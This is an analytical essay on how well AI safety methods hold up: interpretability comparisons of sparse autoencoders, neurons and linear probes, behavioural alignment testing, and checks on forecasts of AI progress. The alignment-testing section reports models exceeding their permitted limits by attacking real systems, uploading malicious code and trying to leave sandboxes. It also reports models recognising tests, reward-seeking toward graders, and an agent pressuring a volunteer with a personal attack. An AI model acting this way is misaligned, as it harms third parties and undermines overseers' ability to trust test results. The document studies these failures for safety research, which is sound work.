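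The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A probe using a single SAE unit could not fit even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 units could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUROC on the unfamiliar examples fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstruction had lost some of the information the task required.

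Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority, though they kept SAEs as a tool. They said they would not have made this decision because of this experiment alone. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge, and most of the successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

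### Was it the wrong test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. Marks argued on LessWrong that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not improve a probe, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts may not generalise better than one that uses many. Smith and colleagues had raised the related possibility that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts.

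Marks also saw more value in interpretability where researchers have no labelled examples of what they want to find. In one experiment, a classifier guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. A researcher could read the SAE unit descriptions and switch off the units about gender without any data labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. That makes the experiment less impressive, but some biases will have no obvious words to delete.

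Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe looks for the researcher's idea of harmful intent, while an SAE should find the model's own, which may differ slightly. On this view, a fairer test would be whether SAE units help predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

SAEs have done better at discovery, when researchers do not know what to look for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed an SAE unit that seemed to respond to question marks. It separated harmful from harmless examples very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe that later performed best. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used an SAE to discover that, in a set of human and AI texts, the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found the same difference with a linear probe, but this comparison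 favored the probe because reproducing a discovery is easier than making it.

Marks and colleagues had also run an "auditing game", in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into it. SAEs at first seemed the best tool, but searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a strong alternative. Audits of real incidents are harder to replace with a probe, because nobody has labelled examples of a failure they did not foresee. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has invested heavily in such audits, including of cases where Claude models attacked real computer systems. This supports looking inside models in general, but supports SAEs only indirectly.

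One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Marks accepted that people who had counted on a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should lower their expectations.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several researchers questioned whether neurons had needed untangling. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits, the chains of components that produce a particular output, were as sparse when traced through neurons as through SAE units.

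In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. It was the only circuit of its kind they had published, and Cammarata knows of none found since.

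Cammarata also estimated how many jobs neurons have in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 percent have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons. The way interpretability is measured clearly matters a great deal. The two projects used different models and tools, and Cammarata says the new estimate depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts and on what counts as one job. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an earlier study of a different model design, found that people could quickly explain 35 percent of neurons in an ordinary model.

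Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. An AI judge given a neuron's description was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

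In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's because it doesn't rule out neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

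If these results hold up, the field greatly overstated how much neurons mix concepts, and that belief was a main reason for building SAEs. But superposition could still exist elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater. The SAEs that DeepMind, Heap and colleagues, and Korznikov and colleagues tested all worked on the residual stream, so they may have been a poor solution to a real problem.

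Neurons have not beaten the simple benchmark either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons needed no labels or extra training, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

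Critics soon tested Goodfire's claims. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons they studied in one model, and its prediction loss rose by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the loss increase to the same 2.9 percent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A model can therefore look cleaner by percentage even though researchers have many more neurons to explain.

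The texts used for testing may matter as much as the models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The request is reasonable because a safety tool has to work when a model behaves unusually.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenged the more basic idea that each direction stands for one concept. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a pattern added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, to produce a different task at each of four strengths. Because Hewitt built the vector to do this, the directions that models learn by themselves may still stand for one concept each. If they don't, comparing SAEs with linear probes may not reveal the problem, since both read concepts from directions. The time-series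 benchmark for electricity demand had the same limitation, because it ignored price just as the utilities did.

### From first claim to change of course

The earliest negative comparison that Kantamneni and colleagues cite is from September 2024, when Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE units were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography. DeepMind first changed its priorities six months later, and by December 2025 its team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering altogether, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that its public tool for steering a model with SAEs was deprecated.

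| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Olah, Cammarata and colleagues publish the car circuit as evidence of superposition |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues use an SAE to split a small model's activations into more understandable parts |
| September 2024 | Chaudhary and Geiger publish a negative comparison |
| January–February 2025 | Heap and colleagues test random networks; Kantamneni and colleagues test 113 datasets |
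| March 2025 | DeepMind gives SAE research lower priority |
| December 2025 | DeepMind's team announces a broader move to practical problems |
| October 2026 | Cammarata rejects the original evidence for superposition |
| December 2026 | Lindsey describes Anthropic's shift towards near-term safety work |

DeepMind changed course 17 months after the first major claim for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while Keynesian economists took about six years to answer Lucas. Interpretability researchers had an easier job because Korznikov and colleagues could train an SAE in about 12 hours, whereas economists had to wait years for new data. The belief that neurons were hopelessly mixed lasted much longer. Cammarata, who had helped find the original example, publicly retracted that belief.

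Anthropic's shift is weaker evidence against the older methods than DeepMind's. Lindsey attributes Anthropic's shift mainly to the growing need for safety investigations and to models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. A team could have changed its priorities for those reasons even if SAEs had worked well.

### What researchers could track

The most direct measure is how much a method outperforms a linear probe on tasks chosen before researchers see any results. Researchers should put equal effort into the method and the probe, and give both access to the same text. This margin can mislead when the probe is nearly perfect, as in DeepMind's test, because it leaves almost no room for another method to do better. The margin also undervalues tools meant for problems with no labelled examples.

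Researchers could also report every score for a trained network next to the score for a randomised copy. If the two are close, a high score is poor evidence that the method has found anything the model learned. But a wide gap may only mean that the random copy was a poor baseline. Heap and colleagues found that randomised networks scored more like trained ones when their weights matched the trained weights in size, so the gap depends partly on how the copy is randomised.

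The best measure of a tool's value for discovery may be how many more hidden behaviours auditors find with it than equally skilled auditors find in the same time without it. The people who plant the behaviours should not also build the tool. Even then, a behaviour that someone trained into a model in an afternoon may be easier to find than one that developed over months of ordinary training.

Researchers could measure how well their explanations predict a model's behaviour on texts that critics choose. For example, a passage that activates a "Colorado" neuron is harder to tell apart from a passage about Utah than from random text. An average can also hide the failures that matter most. A simplified model whose loss is 2.9 percent higher overall may be slightly worse everywhere, or its loss may be almost four times as high on 1 percent of tokens and unchanged on the rest.

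## Checking behavioural tests and training: does good conduct in tests predict good conduct in use?

Most evidence that an AI model is safe comes from watching what it does, not from inspecting its internals. Developers put the model in test situations, train it to behave better and test it again. This method assumes that a model trained and tested until it behaves well will also behave well when it matters. If that assumption is false, the test results are worthless as evidence of safety. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, had attacked real computer systems during a hacking exercise. The company's audit before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

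### How developers test and train a model's conduct

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it has the chance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called alignment tests "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment*.

Testers usually begin with a situation that gives the model an incentive to break a rule, such as a task it cannot finish honestly. They give the model instructions and tools and let it work, often while a second AI model simulates the people and computers the first one interacts with. A grader, usually another AI model with a scoring guide, then reads the record and marks any misconduct. The testers repeat this many times to measure how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of misconduct on models from six developers that summer. As a warning,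 it cited a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train models, is similar. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer who then tests the model on the same kinds of situation used in training is like an economist who judges an equation by the data used to fit it. To measure anything like a post-sample error, the developer needs situations that played no part in training.

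### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make test results misleading. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises. Let m₁ be how often it misbehaves when it believes it is in a test, and m₂ how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. Then

measured rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it classifies as tests and 20 percent of those it classifies as real use, and that it never classifies real use as a test. These figures are invented.

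| Share of tests the model recognises | Misconduct measured in tests | Misconduct in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 20% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 20% |

A tester who saw the measured rate fall from 10.5 to 2 percent would think the model had become much safer, when it had only become better at recognising tests. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is, because some models may be careless when they think they are being tested. If the two rates are swapped, a model that recognises 80 percent of tests has a measured rate of 16.2 percent but misbehaves only 1 percent of the time in use.

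*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. Each model was shown records of AI models at work, drawn from a set of 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and was asked up to five questions about a record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The models' AUROC scores for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than those companies' older models.

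Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. The scores are also valid only if the models answered honestly. The choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than the finding that all of them did much better than guessing.

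Researchers have also counted how often models raise the possibility of a test unprompted. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of the runs that checked for scheming, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29 percent of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown. These percentages come from different tests and counting methods, so they do not form a trend.

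The counts can also change for trivial reasons. Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more remarks about tests than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, attributes most of the increase to Mythos Preview refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently. The reasoning that models write out as they work is useful but incomplete evidence, because they do not write down everything that affects what they do.

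A model's activations may also encode that it is in a test, even when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing this signal changed the models' conduct.

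Anthropic's researchers were fairly relaxed about Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, they argued that behaving better when watched is not sinister, since people do it too. They may be right about the model's motives, but a tester needs to predict what the model will do when it thinks nobody is watching, and a harmless motive does not make that prediction more accurate.

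One remedy is to build tests from real conversations by removing the AI's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found a weakness in this approach. Every model that judged the conversations rated those of Claude models as more like real use, and the difference persisted after the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

### Models that learn to please the grader

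A model's test score can be misleading even if the model does not detect the test. The model may have learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. It then behaves well for as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, and someone who watches only its actions cannot distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish reward-seeking from following developers' wishes. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.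 A model that acts only on its developers' wishes should follow the leaders' preference in both cases.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
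|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The column for a grader that rewards honesty should worry testers, because most alignment tests reward honesty. The later version of the model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, but a tester who saw only this column would conclude that training had made the model more honest, since promise-breaking fell from 24 to 9 percent.

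The team ran a control using trivial choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with graders over users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the models' preferences changed much less. Training had therefore made them more responsive to graders in particular rather than to anyone with authority. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

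The results do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave, because these versions had no safety training. The trend was also clearer on some tasks than others. In the early version, both sets of documents had the side effect of making promise-breaking less common, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

Safety training may not fix bad conduct found in a test. A model trained to stop lying could learn to be honest, or it could learn that its grader penalises lying in that kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from 2025 that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The Lucas critique of economic models applies here too, since an AI's good conduct under a grader may not last once the grader is gone.

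### Simulations that were real

Anthropic first described the 2026 incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the exercise incorrectly, so the model could reach real systems.

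Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 also used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system but stopped when it identified the system as real.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only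 when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which they called biased reasoning.

The audit before release had missed this because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic then built simulations with those features. The table lists the models roughly in order of release, with the share of runs in which each took at least one severely harmful action, or tried to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

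| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates probably overstate how often the models would cause such harm in practice. An AI auditor was trying to provoke them, and in every harmful run the model had concluded, correctly, that something in the situation was fake. These models seem to have behaved worse when they recognised a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave too well. The July incidents were dangerous because a model with the same habit mistook a real situation for a simulated one.

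A decision Anthropic made while training Mythos 5 shows how little warning its alignment tests gave. The company had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task had no legitimate solution, and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

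AISI had its own incident in late July, during tests that deliberately allowed internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times and confirmed 19 actions outside the permitted limits, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code and kept trying after someone warned the developer about it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs.

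In the two organisations' tests, newer models did this much less often, but the organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. In the invented example above, either explanation would produce the same fall in the measured rate.

These incidents all happened in hacking exercises without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks. The incidents are therefore strong evidence of a serious gap in the audit, but we can't infer much from them about how often the models misbehave for ordinary users.

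### Low risk for the wrong reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Among other things, it argued that the company's models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment across most situations. It also acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

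Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

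That last doubt greatly reduces the value of a reassuring result. Suppose that before any tests there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and that a method gives a "low risk" result 95 percent of the time when the risk is low. If it also gives that result 80 percent of the time when the risk is high, a "low risk" result lowers the chance of high risk only from 10 to 8.6 percent. If it gives that result only 10 percent of the time when the risk is high, the chance falls to 1.2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why testers should measure how often a method catches planted problems, as well as how often it gives a "low risk" result.

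The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. An argument that depends on limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the capabilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

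### Evidence that conduct is improving

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic about the trend. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he argued that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. He saw little sign of models scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others. If that continues, oversight can improve even when models do work that people cannot check unaided.

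Barak called the graphs fake because they illustrate intuitions, not data. Barak did not think the improvement was enough. Models still cheat on tasks and are sometimes dishonest, and the stakes rise as people give them more important work. Barak expected that if models started to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

Anthropic's investigation provides some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. Its researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 60 simulated runs per model. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The company had not tracked this behaviour closely before the incidents, so it probably did not train the models to do well on this measure. An experiment also supports this view. The researchers took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with more alignment exercises.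 The resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

But progress was uneven. Mythos 5 scored worse than its predecessor Mythos Preview, which averaged about 2.4. In the hacking simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than the older Opus 4.6, although they tried to leave the sandbox much less often.

Developers also keep training against whatever misconduct they can see, so visible misconduct should fall whether or not hidden misconduct does. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has taught a model to game published alignment scores. An improvement is more convincing when it appears on a test that the developer neither trained on nor used to choose between versions of the model.

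### Estimating how many flaws remain

A list of the flaws that testers have found does not show how many they have missed. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two audit teams that examine the same model separately can use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

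Suppose that team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, and that 6 flaws are on both lists. Team B found 6 of team A's 12, or half. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 10 flaws imply a total of 20. In general,

estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 5 would have given an estimated total of 24, with 7 still to find, while an overlap of 7 would have given about 17, with about 2 still to find.

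The calculation assumes that the teams' chances of finding a flaw are independent. If both use the same kind of test, they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose that 10 more flaws appear only in exercises lasting many hours, which neither team tried. The lists and the estimate would stay the same, but there would be 30 flaws in total, 14 of them undiscovered. If the teams instead divide the work between them, the estimate will be too high, because few flaws will appear on both lists even if the teams have found nearly everything.

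Anthropic's searches for incidents show how easily the calculation can reassure people. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company later found a fourth among transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This broader search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The formula gives an estimated total of (3 × 4)/3 = 4, which would leave no incidents undiscovered. But the same company ran both searches and relied on AI models to read the transcripts, so both could easily have missed the same incidents. METR's separate investigation, which Anthropic has agreed to, should be a better second search.

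### What else testers could measure

Testers could track what share of serious problems they find through planned alignment tests. For the five incidents in these accounts, the share is zero. Anthropic found its four by searching old transcripts, and AISI's happened during a test of hacking ability. But the share falls when a developer searches old records thoroughly and finds more problems there, so a developer could keep it at 100% by never looking. Testers would therefore need to report how thoroughly people searched alongside the share. AISI, for example, had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

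They could also state how large a failure rate their tests can rule out. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 2 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all of 150 runs, so a perfect score cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate just below 2 percent. Over a million similar tasks, that rate would produce nearly 20,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so the true uncertainty is larger.

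Other quantities would test that resemblance more directly.

| Quantity | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in monitored use, compared with a rate forecast from tests | The real rate is well above the forecast | Monitors miss some misconduct, so the real rate looks too low |
| Ability to recognise tests | It rises while measured misconduct falls | Conduct may be improving at the same time, for separate reasons |
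| Difference between crude and realistic versions of the same test | Conduct gets worse as the test becomes more realistic | A model may be reckless in the crude version because it thinks nothing is real, which hides the difference |
| Sensitivity to the grader's preferences | It grows during training | The invented documents may change the model's conduct in other ways |

The forecast of misconduct in use is the closest equivalent to an economist's ex ante forecast, and making it requires no theory of what the model believes or wants. The developer has to publish the forecast before release and say which kinds of use it covers. Otherwise, a high rate of misconduct could just mean that people had started giving the model riskier work.

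## Checking forecasts of AI progress

METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so a developer who relies on it also needs to know how soon models will improve. Forecasters estimate this mainly by surveying AI researchers, running tournaments that they later score, and extending trends. Enough of these forecasts have come due to check them, and most of the errors since 2022 have been underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

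### Surveys of researchers

Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The same survey in 2022 had given 2060. This forecast is a poor basis for a safety plan because it moved 13 years closer in about a year.

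The date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90, 30 and 10 percent, their mean is 43 percent and their median is 30. Either is defensible, but if analysts switch from one to the other between surveys, the combined forecast will change even if the researchers' opinions have not.

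### The 2022 tournament

Survey forecasts about 2047 cannot be checked for decades, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also included short-term questions. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 answers were known. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to results that AI models later achieved.

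| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so one misjudgement could have caused all four misses, much as one recession upset the forecasts of nearly all the western utilities. If the results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they always occurred together, the chance by the superforecasters' figures could be as high as 2.3 percent.

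The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two naive rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock had found much the same with political experts. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well. A forecast of no change would have been terrible for AI benchmarks, so forecasters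 need a separate score for each subject.

### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median estimate as about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow, and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

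Experts on the Institute's newer panel, LEAP, came closer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened in the first of the fifteen years the forecast covered. Giving 60 percent to something that happens is not an error, but spreading that 60 percent evenly over the fifteen years puts only about 4 percent in the first.

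A broader count shows the panel was not just unlucky about one famous problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI could match the best high-school students at the Olympiad.

People who followed the subject closely were surprised too. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group, that models were roughly at the level of a contest problem, though one could probably get more out of them with some work. The Algorithmic Bridge called this assessment obsolete by May. Litt was describing current models, not forecasting, but a planner could have relied on his description for only a few months. In October, Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that one of OpenAI's new results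 was something he had considered "complete science fiction".

Todd gave only a 7 percent chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027. He attributes this mistake to thinking there might be a large gap between the hard problems in benchmarks, which have known answers, and problems that need a new idea. Models then went from 40 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, and solved open problems during the same period.

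A count of solved problems is a poor measure of progress over time unless it comes with the number attempted. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had tried, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. If OpenAI gave its next model the same problems, the change in that percentage would measure progress better than another list of successes.

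### Extending the task-length trend

The most influential trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, which compares models by the length of task they can complete. Length here means the time a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t. One way to write the curve is

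p = 1/(1 + e^(−b(log₂H − log₂t)))

Here b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is shorter by 1.39/b doublings. For example, if b is 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about 2 hours.

Forecasters assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, but choosing that rate is difficult. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at four months.

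These rates give a naive benchmark for the LEAP panel, which forecast the 80 percent horizon in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The first two rows extend the trend from April 20. The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecast | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
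| Doubling every 210 days | 3.5 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 2037 |

For the end of 2026, the superforecasters and experts forecast almost exactly what the old, slow trend implied. For the 8-hour mark, they expected even slower growth. There was no sign of a slowdown, though they may have had reasons to expect one. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

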